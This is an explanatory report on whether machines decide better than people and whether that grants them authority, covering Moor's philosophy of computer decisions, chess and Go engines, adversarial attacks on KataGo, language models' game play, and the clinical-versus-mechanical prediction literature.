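# Can computers make better decisions than people, and should they then be the ones to decide?

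## What does it mean to say that a computer decides better than a person?

Machine decision-making is the use of computers to make choices that a person would otherwise make, such as which move to play in a board game, which drug to give for an infection or whom to approve for a loan. Computers have been stronger than the best human chess players for decades, and in some other fields they now choose more accurately than trained people. This has led to two debates. The first is about how good the machines' choices are and how anyone could tell. The second is about who should make the final decision once a machine chooses well, which is as much a question of ethics and law as of computing. People often confuse the two debates because "the computer decides better" can sound like an answer to both.

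Two examples help to keep them apart. In the first, a chess player in a tournament wants to win and must choose among a few dozen legal moves while her clock runs. In the second, a judge must decide whether a man charged with a crime will wait for his trial at home or in jail. In U.S. federal courts, the U.S. Code (2024) assigns this decision to a "judicial officer" and sets out its purpose. As Golash, Hirsch and Sheehey explain in their monograph on the federal Bail Reform Act, the officer must release the defendant on his own promise to return, or on an unsecured bond, unless that would not reasonably assure his appearance in court or would endanger others.

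### What a decision is

The philosopher James Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, distinguished two senses of "making a decision". In the narrow sense, a decision is the selection of a course of action, however the decider arrived at it. Someone who picks a card during a card trick has made one. In the broad sense, a decision also includes finding the options, weighing them and choosing on that basis, as a checkers player does. A judge who flipped a coin would decide only in the narrow sense. Moor argued that computers can decide in the broad sense too. Some philosophers dispute this, but we can compare the quality of a program's moves with that of a grandmaster's without first settling how either arrived at them.

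It matters which selection the machine made. Moor imagines a company spokesman who announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when all the computer did was work out which 20% of the employees had the least seniority. People chose the layoff, its size and the criterion. The same confusion can arise with bail. A program can estimate a defendant's chance of missing his court date without selecting anything. Someone still has to set the level of risk at which a defendant goes to jail, and whoever sets it has made a large part of every decision that follows.

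Decision quality is how well a decision-maker's choices serve a stated aim, judged over many cases. The rules of chess supply the aim. The bail statute also supplies aims, but it does not set how many missed court dates weigh as much as one assault, or as a year in jail for a man who would have come back. A program needs some such weighting before it can recommend anything. This is one reason to take seriously the objection in a later commentary, *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, that values are intertwined with computer decision-making and that people cannot simply keep them out of the machine's control. At the least, "better" is shorthand for the claim that the machine serves a particular aim better than particular people do, in a particular kind of case.

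### Good decisions and lucky outcomes

The comparison has to cover many cases because the outcome of a single case is poor evidence about the decision behind it. The psychologists Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked twenty students to rate medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician went ahead. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded, and −0.05 when they read that the man had died. The physician had the same information both times, and the students knew everything the physician knew. Across all the matched pairs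 of cases, the version with the good outcome scored 0.70 higher. The sample was small, but the design probably understated the effect, because many students remembered their earlier answers and repeated them.

Without the operation, the man can expect 10 more years of life. With it, he has a 92% chance of 15 more years and an 8% chance of none, an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 years. If only years of life count, operating is the better choice by 3.8 years, and it will still have been the better choice if he dies during surgery.

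Now suppose that another physician operates on a man with the same prospects, but whose risk of dying from the operation is 50%. On average the man would live 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 years, 2.5 fewer than without the operation. This is a bad decision (the break-even risk is one in three), even though half of such patients survive the operation. If each physician treats one patient, both patients live in 46% of cases and both die in 4%. In another 4%, the careful physician's patient dies and the reckless physician's patient lives. So more than half the time, comparing the two outcomes would either not reveal who decided better or suggest the wrong physician. The difference becomes clear if each treats a hundred patients, because about 8 of the careful physician's patients will die and about 50 of the reckless physician's.

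Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can be evidence of how good a decision was. Outcomes are informative across a series of similar decisions, just as repeated draws from an unfamiliar deck reveal how many of its cards are red. They are also fair evidence when the evaluator does not know what the decision-maker knew, since a disaster then gives some reason to suspect that the decision-maker ignored a warning. Both points apply to machines. A single robbery by a released defendant does not show that the judge, or the program that advised her, chose badly, just as a single brilliant move does not show that a chess player is strong.

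### Records and reasons

Long records are easier to get in some fields than in others. Moor describes this as a difference between clear and fuzzy standards. Under clear standards, people can classify every decision, or every series of decisions, as correct or incorrect. His example is betting on a horse, which either wins or loses. Under fuzzy standards, at least some decisions can't be classified this way, such as a person's choice of career or a professor's grade for an essay. Most decisions fall between these extremes.

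The distinction matters because Moor recognises two main kinds of evidence that a decision-maker is competent, the record of its decisions and the justifications it offers for them, and how much each counts depends on the standards. Under clear standards, competence can be judged almost entirely on the record. A bettor who routinely picks winners does not need to explain how, and one who loses gets little credit for his explanations. Justifications matter mainly when there is no record or when people have reason to distrust it. As the standards become fuzzier, it gets harder to record which decisions were correct, so the justifications count for more. A colleague can check why a given essay got a B, for example, even though nobody can count a professor's "correct" grades.

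Chess is near the clear end, though players usually win or lose whole games rather than single moves. When Moor wrote, Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which improved by playing, had already beaten a human champion, but Moor still wanted a substantial record against a variety of opponents before he would consider its competence established.

Moor puts judicial decisions under fuzzy standards. That seems right for a bail order as a whole, but some parts of it have clearer standards. Whether a released defendant came back to court is a matter of fact. Nobody observes whether a detained defendant would have come back, so studies that compare judges with algorithms have to find a way around this. How much liberty to give up for how much safety is not a matter of fact. So when someone reports that a program does better than judges at bail, the claim may cover the whole order or only the prediction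 in it.

Moor's example of a machine that gives reasons is MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on antibiotics for bacterial infections. It had more than 200 rules, each linking a set of conditions to a conclusion, and it could explain how it had reached its advice. A physician could therefore check the advice without knowing how often MYCIN had been right before. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommended therapies acceptable in 75% of cases.

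That figure cannot show that a program decides better than experts, because a program judged by their approval can at best equal them, and a recommendation better than theirs might count against it. Moor thought a machine could conceivably overcome this limit by giving justifications so good, from detailed precedents to a superb theory of justice, that people would come to rate it as more competent than the experts. But reasons have a weakness that a trustworthy record does not, which is that a fluent person or machine can produce good reasons for a choice reached in some other way. MYCIN largely avoided this problem because it displayed the same rules it used to reach its recommendations. Moor also mentioned inspecting the program as a further source of evidence. He considered this inessential in principle, since people judge one another competent without looking inside each other's heads,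 but useful in practice when a machine cannot explain itself or when good general performance hides a bug.

### Ability, authority and accountability

Evidence that a computer decides better than a person shows that it has an ability, and Moor distinguishes the ability to make decisions from the power to make them. Many people may be able to make the decisions of a president of the United States, but only one person at a time has the power to make them, and that power comes from an election under the Constitution. This report uses "decision authority" for what Moor calls power, meaning the recognised standing to have one's decision take effect. A spectator at a chess tournament with a chess program on his phone can probably find better moves than either player, but he has no authority to play them. Similarly, a law professor who would make wiser bail orders than the judge has no authority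 to issue them.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor or superior. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens argues that without possible consequences the actor is only providing information. He also treats accountability as retrospective, so consultation beforehand does not count.

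A bad move can lose the chess player the game, but usually nobody can oblige her to justify it, so she is hardly accountable in Bovens's sense. A judge who jails a man before his trial, by contrast, may have to defend the order before a higher court that can overturn it. If a program had made the judge's decision, someone would have to work out who owed that court an explanation.

### How much authority a machine can hold

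Authority comes in degrees, and engineers have long used scales to describe them. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors design standard, lists ten levels, from a system that offers no assistance to one that acts without any human intervention. Three degrees matter most for the question of who decides.

| Degree of authority | What the system does on the FAA's ladder | What it would look like in a bail court |
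|---|---|---|
| The machine advises | Lists the options, narrows them down, suggests one, or carries one out once a person approves | The judge sees a recommendation and issues the order |
| The machine acts unless vetoed | Allows a person a limited time to stop it before it acts | The program's order takes effect at five o'clock unless the judge blocks it |
| The machine acts with no veto | Acts, and informs people afterwards or not at all | The program's order takes effect at once |

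The middle degree ranges from a judge with few cases and a day to review them, who has a real veto, to one with thirty seconds per file, who has almost none. In some settings a veto makes no sense. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) gives the example of airbags, where a person has no time to intervene.

Shneiderman mainly objects to using a ladder at all. A ladder has only one dimension, so it implies that more automation always means less human control, and he thinks good design can provide a lot of both. A surgical robot, for instance, lets a surgeon make more precise incisions in places that are hard to reach. His objection is fair for whole systems, but it is weaker if the ladder describes a single decision, because a machine can have full authority over one decision and none over the next. The robot may steady the blade without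 the surgeon being able to veto it, while the surgeon alone chooses where to cut.

A machine's capability also does not determine its place on the ladder. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define the autonomy of an AI agent (a software system that takes actions within some environment) as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without its user's involvement. They treat this as a choice separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a much weaker one can run unattended on a simple task. Moor makes the same point about presidents.

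### From "it decides better" to "it should decide"

"The program makes better bail decisions than the judge, so the program should make them" has the look of a short and sensible argument. As it stands it is invalid. The premise is about quality and the conclusion is about authority, and nothing in the sentence connects them. To get from one to the other, a person would have to add something like the following:

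1. The comparison holds where the machine will work, for the same kinds of cases and against the people who would otherwise decide them.
2. The aim in the comparison is the right aim, and it leaves out nothing important enough to change the verdict.
3. The improvement survives the handover, so that under the proposed degree of authority the decisions that take effect really are better.
4. Nobody has a claim to make the decision, by election, by law or because it concerns their own life, that outweighs the improvement.
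5. Somebody can still answer for the result, or else the improvement is worth the loss of accountability.

Premises 1 and 3 are empirical, so more data can support or undermine them. The others are at least partly about values, and data from test games or court files could not settle them alone. In its standard, the FAA treats competence as necessary but not sufficient for automation. It advises designers to automate only functions that machines perform well and, where uncertainty and risk are greater, to let automation do no more than suggest a preferred option.

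In tournament chess, the empirical premises are easy to accept, but the conclusion is still false. A tournament is meant to find out which person chooses better moves, so the rules forbid players to consult an engine, however strong. With bail, people can reasonably dispute all five premises. Someone can consistently accept that a program would choose more accurately and still hold that only a judge may send a person to jail, so anyone who wants to install the program has to defend more than its accuracy.

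## How did computers come to beat people at chess and other games?

Chess programs, called engines, look ahead through possible moves and judge the positions those moves lead to. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, trace this two-part design to the mathematician Claude Shannon, who proposed it in 1950, before any computer could play a full game. Engines still follow it, but they now look much further ahead. In the past decade, the best engines have also come to judge positions by what they learned from examples rather than by rules that people wrote.

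### How an engine picks a move

The possible continuations of a game form a tree, with the current position as the root and each legal move as a branch to a new position. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so the tree has about 1,200 positions after one move by each side and nearly two billion after three moves by each side. No computer can follow the tree to the end of the game, so the engine stops at some depth and applies an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number, positive if the position favours the engine and negative if it favours the opponent. In older engines the formula mostly counted pieces (one point for a pawn, about three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook, nine for a queen), with adjustments for things like an exposed king.

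Suppose the engine can play move A or move B, and the opponent has two possible replies to each:

| | Value after reply 1 | Value after reply 2 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | +1 | +3 | +1 |
| Move B | −2 | +9 | −2 |

The minimax rule is to assume that the opponent will choose the reply with the lowest value for the engine. That makes move A worth +1 and move B worth −2, so the engine plays A. Move B has the better average and could lead to the best position in the tree, where the engine has won a queen, but the opponent has no reason to give away a queen. In a deeper tree, the engine works backwards from the ends in the same way, taking the lowest value on the opponent's turns and the highest on its own.

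Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same choice with less work. After evaluating both replies to A, the engine can count on +1 from that move. It then evaluates the first reply to B and gets −2. The opponent can hold B to −2 or lower, so B can't be better than A, and the engine skips the last position. This saves one position out of four, but the saving grows quickly with the size of the tree. With 35 moves at every turn and three moves by each side, the engine needs to evaluate about 86,000 of the 1.8 billion end positions in the best case, which requires examining the strongest moves first. If it had started with B in the example, it would have had to evaluate all four positions.

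The numbers at the ends of the tree are only estimates, and minimax passes their errors up the tree. If the evaluation function misjudges a type of position, searching deeper helps only when the search goes far enough for the consequences to show up on the board.

### Learned evaluation and self-play

For decades, experts wrote evaluation functions by hand and tuned them by trial and error. In 2017 the company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which started with only the rules. Its evaluation came from a neural network, a program with millions of numbers that are adjusted by training on examples. For any position, the network produces a probability for each move and a forecast of the game's result.

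AlphaZero got its examples by playing against itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes the same procedure in KataGo, a program for the board game Go. On each turn, the program uses its network to search ahead. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities better match the moves the search favored, and its forecasts better match the results of the games. The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so this training improves the network, which in turn improves later searches.

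AlphaZero also searched differently. Shannon had distinguished engines that search fairly uniformly from engines that search only the promising lines, and AlphaZero was clearly the second kind. Its method, Monte Carlo tree search, grows the tree one position at a time and mostly explores moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, examined about 60 million. In a 1,000-game match between the two, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

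Conventional engines still had room to improve after that match. Stockfish's developers rated version 11, which still had a handwritten evaluation, 150 points above the version that first lost to AlphaZero. But learning also helped a lot. Version 12 added a small neural network, fast enough to use inside an alpha-beta search, and Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, reported a gain of about 130 points over version 11. The Stockfish team removed the handwritten evaluation altogether in version 16.1. According to the Stockfish release notes, the workflow for version 18 lets the team train networks on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero. So the most successful engine now combines the older kind of search with judgement that another program learned largely by playing itself.

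A good enough network can play well without searching ahead. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) describes a DeepMind network that picks its move directly from the board and reached a rating of 2895 at blitz, a fast form of chess, on the website Lichess.

### Matches against people

Moor credited Arthur Samuel's checkers program with beating a "human champion." This was Robert Nealey, who lost a game to it in 1962. Nealey was a strong player, but Samuel's employer, IBM, exaggerated when it billed him as a former Connecticut champion and one of the best players in the country. He seems to have won his first state title only in 1966, and he won a rematch against the program in 1963 with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, who were competing for the world championship. Moor was right to want a longer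 record, because one game had made the program look much better than it was.

In chess, the most famous contest was between Garry Kasparov, the world champion, and IBM's Deep Blue, which could examine up to 200 million positions a second. They played two matches of six games. In Philadelphia in February 1996, Deep Blue won the first game but lost the match 4–2. IBM improved the machine, and in New York in May 1997 it won 3½–2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. Kasparov resigned one of the two games he lost in a position that analysts soon afterwards thought he could have drawn.

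The score of the 1997 match alone could not show that Deep Blue was the better player, because only three games had a winner. If two players are equally strong, each has a 50% chance of winning at least two of three decisive games. IBM turned down a rematch and retired the machine.

The next few matches were close. Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title, drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz in 2002. Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior and 2–2 with X3D Fritz in 2003. Engines then began to win clearly. In 2005 Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the ten best players in the world, by 5½–½. In late 2006 Deep Fritz, running on an ordinary personal computer, beat Kramnik 4–2 without losing a game, although in one game Kramnik overlooked a checkmate on the next move. That was the last serious match on even terms between a reigning world champion and an engine. Later contests usually gave the person a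 handicap, such as an extra pawn. Some players had already begun to team up with engines as "centaurs".

### How large the gap is now

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The difference between two ratings gives the score a player should expect per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

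Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. A player rated 200 points below his opponent has an expected score of about 0.24. If the gap is 800 points, the exponent is 2, so the weaker player's expected score is 1/101, or about 0.01. In a hundred games he would score about one point, for example from two draws and 98 losses.

The best chess engine is rated roughly 800 points above the best person. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reports that in April 2026 the Computer Chess Rating Lists, which rank engines, had Stockfish at 3652 and Leela Chess Zero at 3444. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated person, has stood near 2840 in recent years. The Stockfish project released version 19 in September 2026 and claims a gain of up to 44 points over version 18.

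Strictly speaking, though, Carlsen's and Stockfish's ratings can't be compared directly, because he earned his in games against people and Stockfish earned its in games against other engines. The formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every engine's rating would leave all predictions about games between engines unchanged but widen the apparent gap to Carlsen by 500. Ratings from different pools can differ even for very similar players. The DeepMind network reached 2895 against people on Lichess, while *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) tested what appears to be a closely related model from the same research against versions of Stockfish and estimated its rating at 2682.

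Matches between people and engines would be a fairer comparison, but there is little reason to hold them any more. The closest thing to a direct estimate comes from the Stockfish developers, who thought that version 11 would be on a par with the human champion if it had only a thousandth of his thinking time. If he had two hours for a game, the engine would have about seven seconds for all of its moves. The developers were guessing about their own program, but there have been eight major releases since version 11. The size of the gap is uncertain, but engines are clearly ahead, since Kramnik was already losing to a much weaker program in 2006.

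### Other games

Programs have had similar success in many other games, with some differences that matter.

| Game | Date | Program and opponents | Result | Hidden information? | Cooperation needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 1979 | BKG 9.8 against Luigi Villa, world champion | Program won 7–1 | No, but dice add luck | No |
| Checkers | 1994 | Chinook against Marion Tinsley, world champion | Six draws, then Tinsley withdrew because of illness | No | No |
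| Go | 2016 | AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles | Program won 4–1 | No | No |
| Poker, two players | 2017 | Libratus against four professionals | Program won about $1.8 million in chips over 120,000 hands | Yes, the opponent's cards | No |
| Poker, six players | 2019 | Pluribus against professionals | Program won about 5 big blinds (the larger forced bet) per 100 hands over 10,000 hands | Yes, the opponents' cards | No |
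| StarCraft II | 2019 | AlphaStar against players on a public server | Program ranked above 99.8% of active players | Yes, most of the map | No |
| Diplomacy | 2022 | Cicero against 82 people in an online league | Program scored more than twice the average over 40 games | Yes, private talks and secret orders | Yes |

The backgammon result makes the program look better than it was. Hans Berliner, who wrote it, concluded afterwards that Villa had played better and that the program had rolled better dice. Programs reached the level of the best backgammon players only in the 1990s, when Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned the game by playing itself. In checkers, the evidence is stronger than six draws and a withdrawal suggest. In 2007 Chinook's developers, led by Jonathan Schaeffer, proved that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly, so a program that follows the proof can't lose to anyone.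 No match could establish that, and nobody has a comparable proof for chess or Go.

Hidden information makes a game harder to program, but people have not stayed ahead in such games. A poker program can't see its opponent's cards, so it can't simply search for the best reply to them. It also has to mix bluffs with honest bets so that its betting doesn't reveal its own cards. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) nonetheless describes the poker programs Libratus and Pluribus as superhuman. It makes more modest claims about AlphaStar, which it says rivalled top professionals, and Cicero, which it says played Diplomacy at a human level.

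Diplomacy is also the only game in the table in which players have to talk one another into alliances. Programs learn this skill poorly through self-play, because practising with copies of themselves teaches them what those copies will agree to rather than what people will agree to. Cicero's developers at Meta therefore trained it partly on games and messages from people. Cicero's result is also harder to interpret than a match against a champion, because a good score in Diplomacy depends on how the other six players treat you, and the players in Cicero's league varied widely in skill.

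### Weaknesses in strong Go programs

In the early 2020s, when computers' superiority over people seemed as settled in Go as in chess, Wang and colleagues built programs that beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in more than 97% of games. KataGo was running at superhuman strength, yet the programs that beat it were so bad at Go that amateurs could beat them.

The researchers kept a copy of KataGo fixed and trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat that copy. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its inner workings. It trained first against weak, early versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it started to win. The first successful adversary exploited the rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked in 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo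 played with little or no search.

The researchers then blocked the trick with a simple rule about passing and trained a new adversary, which found a more serious weakness. In Go, players place stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. The adversary lets KataGo form a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late, and it loses the whole ring. More search reduced the problem, but even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the adversary won 72% of the games. The attack used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

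Elo ratings can't describe this situation. A rating gives each player one number, so if KataGo beats professionals and amateurs beat the adversary, the formula predicts that KataGo will beat the adversary almost every time, when in fact the opposite happened. KataGo is far stronger than people on average across the positions that come up in normal games, but it handles a certain type of position worse than an amateur does.

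Other strong programs have the same weakness. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists five that the ring attack defeats, including ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and FineArt. Human experts have also learned the attack and used it to beat top programs consistently without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to repair the problem:

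- KataGo's developer had been adding examples of the ring attack to its training since December 2022. The updated network never lost to the original adversary, but after some retraining the adversary won again with a slight variation. An adversary of this type won 56% of games against a KataGo network from May 2024, even when KataGo examined about 65,000 positions per move. Another adversary won with a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason.
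- The researchers alternated between training KataGo against an adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. The final version nearly always beat the earlier adversaries. A newly trained adversary won 81% of games against it at a moderate level of search, after using less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defence.
- They replaced the type of neural network that KataGo uses with a different one, in case the old design was to blame. The new program played at a professional level and lost to ring attacks too.

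The repairs made attacks harder and required attackers to use more computation, especially when KataGo searched a lot. But a person who has seen the trick explained once can avoid all its variations, whereas the networks had trouble with rings of a new size or shape even after training on many others. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself rarely sees positions that its own style does not lead to, so it can misjudge them for a long time without losing a game.

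There is less evidence of this kind about chess. According to the notes for Stockfish 18, however, it judges fortresses much better than earlier versions did. A fortress is a position in which one side is well behind in material but the other side cannot break through. Earlier versions were already far stronger than any person, but they could still badly misjudge positions that a good player would recognise as drawn.

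### How well general language models play

General language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play much worse than engines, which are built to play one game or a few. In early 2026, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had models from five companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek) play chess against one another, with 40 games between each pair. On every turn, the model received a written description of the position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. It lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in four attempts.

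The best two models were Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, rated 1325 and 1297. OpenAI's o3 was rated 1009, its GPT-5.2 933, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 236. These ratings come from another separate pool, in which the researchers set the weakest model, DeepSeek V3.2, to zero, so they can't be compared directly with chess club ratings. Most models played the opening reasonably well, probably because they had memorised standard moves, and went wrong later. The weakest often needed more than ten retries to finish a game. A common mistake was to leave their own king in check.

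*LLM CHESS* (2025) roughly compared language models with human players by testing them against an engine whose skill levels have estimated ratings on chess.com, where the average user is rated about 611 and Carlsen 2839. Only o3 did better than the average user. Gemini 3 Pro's lead of about 300 points over o3 suggests that the best models of early 2026 were well above that average but still far below a master. Companies have released stronger models since then, so these results are probably out of date.

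The models' weakness at chess seems to come from what they learned, because a language model trained specifically on chess can play well. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* estimates the rating of one such model at 2630, which is grandmaster level. A general model that can run other programs could also use Stockfish, but the Game Arena rules did not allow this.

Skill at one game was a poor predictor of skill at another. Gemini 3 Pro came first at chess but lost money at poker, while GPT-5.2 came fourth at chess and won the most at poker. A claim that a machine decides better than people at some task therefore needs evidence from that task, even if the machine does well at a similar one.

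### Why superiority can be proved in games

Games have a fixed aim. The rules of chess define winning, so a defeated player can't object that the engine was pursuing the wrong goal. Even in games, researchers sometimes have to spell out the aim. In the poker tests, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had to instruct the models to maximise their expected winnings, because a model might otherwise have played cautiously to protect its chips, or to entertain.

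Games also end in a result that everyone can see, so nobody needs an expert to approve an engine's moves. The evaluation of MYCIN was limited because its score depended on whether experts agreed with it. An engine can play a move that every grandmaster dislikes and show that they were wrong by winning the game.

Finally, people can repeat games as often as they like, from the same starting point and with the sides reversed. Stockfish's developers test new versions in pairs of games, and the poker researchers dealt each set of cards twice with the players' seats swapped, so that neither model could win just by getting better cards. Repetition matters most when the difference in strength is small. A player who is 5 Elo points stronger than the opponent is expected to score 50.7%. Distinguishing that reliably from an even contest would take about 19,000 games, assuming no draws. A person playing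 one game a day would need more than fifty years to play that many, but engines can do it quickly on donated computers.

However, repeated play only tests a program on the positions that come up. The Go program KataGo trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor, nearly all of it spent playing against itself, and still didn't learn to protect a ring of stones.

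## Outside games, which decisions do machines make better than people?

Psychologists were comparing experts with formulas decades before computers could play chess well. Most of this work compares predictions, such as whether a parolee will commit another crime or which disease a patient has. A prediction is only part of a decision, but much of the rest depends on it.

### Experts against formulas

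In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people paroled from Illinois prisons. He predicted how each person would do on parole by counting how many of 21 facts, such as age, type of crime and number of earlier offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

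The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 comparisons of clinical and mechanical prediction in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, an expert thinks over the information and forms a judgement. In mechanical prediction, a fixed rule turns the information into a forecast, so everyone who applies the rule gets the same answer. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the rule did at least as well as the experts in every study. Meehl had scored one study for the experts, but it contained a statistical error and should have counted as a tie.

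In two early studies, simple rules predicted outcomes as well as professionals did, or better. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin had counsellors predict the grades of new college students. The counsellors saw test scores, school records, a personality inventory and an eight-page questionnaire, and they interviewed each student. A formula that used only an aptitude test and high school grades predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better. In 1941 Phyllis Wittman used the sum of 30 ratings, many of them psychiatrists' own impressions, to predict how 343 patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Her scale put about 81% of the patients in the right category out of five, compared with about 45% for the psychiatric staff. The staff also judged the results of the treatment, which probably made their own predictions look better than they were.

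William Grove later led a much larger analysis. He and his colleagues looked for every study in English since the 1920s that compared human and mechanical predictions about health or behaviour. They included only studies in which both methods predicted the same cases and the experts had at least as much information as the rule. They found 136 such studies, with 617 comparisons. For each study they took the median difference in accuracy, and they counted one method as better only if the gap was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct.

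By that standard, the rule did better in 64 studies, the experts did better in 8, and the two were roughly even in the other 64. In the full report, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues put the average advantage of mechanical prediction at about 10%. It was clearly better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis. The experts' training and experience made little difference, and the eight studies in which they did better had no obvious feature in common.

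Grove and Meehl call this literature "almost 100% consistent", which is too strong because nearly half the studies were ties. They argue that a tie should count for the rule because a rule costs less to apply. That is a reasonable argument for using the rule, but it doesn't show that the rule is more accurate. Meehl was also defending his own thesis. Still, the experts rarely won, even though they had more information than the rule in most of the studies.

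### Why crude rules are good enough

Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, explained the result by dividing an expert's judgement into two tasks. He argued that people are good at choosing and measuring the relevant facts but bad at combining them. In one study he cites, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They rated features of each biopsy and then the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had practically no relationship to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the same doctors' ratings of the features did predict survival time.

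The formulas in question are linear models, which multiply each fact by a weight and add up the results. Dawes gives the example of two applicants to a graduate programme. Applicant A has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and applicant B has 680 and 3.7. Serious applicants have test scores between 500 and 800 and grades between 3.0 and 4.0, so a simple way to put the two on the same scale is to ask how far up each range an applicant stands:

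| | Test score | Grades | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 250/300 = 0.83 | 0.3/1.0 = 0.30 | 1.13 |
| Applicant B | 180/300 = 0.60 | 0.7/1.0 = 0.70 | 1.30 |

With equal weights, the rule picks B. It would switch to A only if the test score counted more than about 1.7 times as much as the grades.

A professor who reads the same two files might prefer A on Monday, when she notices the 750, and B on Tuesday. This inconsistency makes her ratings less accurate predictors of students' success. Suppose ratings based on her usual weights would have a correlation of 0.50 with students' later success (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), but random day-to-day variation makes up 36% of the variance in her actual ratings. The correlation of her actual ratings then falls to 0.50 × √0.64 = 0.40. A formula that applied her usual weights the same way every time would have a correlation of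 0.50.

Researchers have built such copies of real experts by fitting a formula to their past judgements. Dawes compares the copies with the experts themselves and with two cruder kinds of formula. One gives all the facts equal weight. The other gives them random weights, except that each fact counts in the right direction. The numbers are correlations with the true result:

| What people predicted | Experts or judges | Copy of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
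|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

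The copies beat the people they copied in all five cases, so consistency helps. But random weights did about as well as the copies, and equal weights did better, so the judges' weights seem to have added little beyond knowing which facts were good signs and which were bad. Different weightings of the same facts produce similar rankings, so precise weights matter less than one might expect. For example, if two facts X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80.

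Some of this evidence is thin. The admissions committee's correlation of 0.19, for example, is based on only 23 of the 111 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale. The correlations are also mostly low. A dean who heard that a formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.4 with later ratings, against 0.2 for the committee's, replied that "twice nothing is nothing." Dawes answered that explaining 16% of the variance is better than explaining 4%, and that nobody had shown the rest to be predictable. Dawes was right to prefer the formula, but the dean's objection was also reasonable, because a rule can be more accurate than every expert and still be wrong about many people.

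### The broken-leg objection

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection to relying on a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a man will go to the cinema tonight. If he broke his leg this morning, anyone who knows about it will predict that he stays home, but the formula has no variable for broken legs. An expert who notices such things should therefore be able to improve on the formula.

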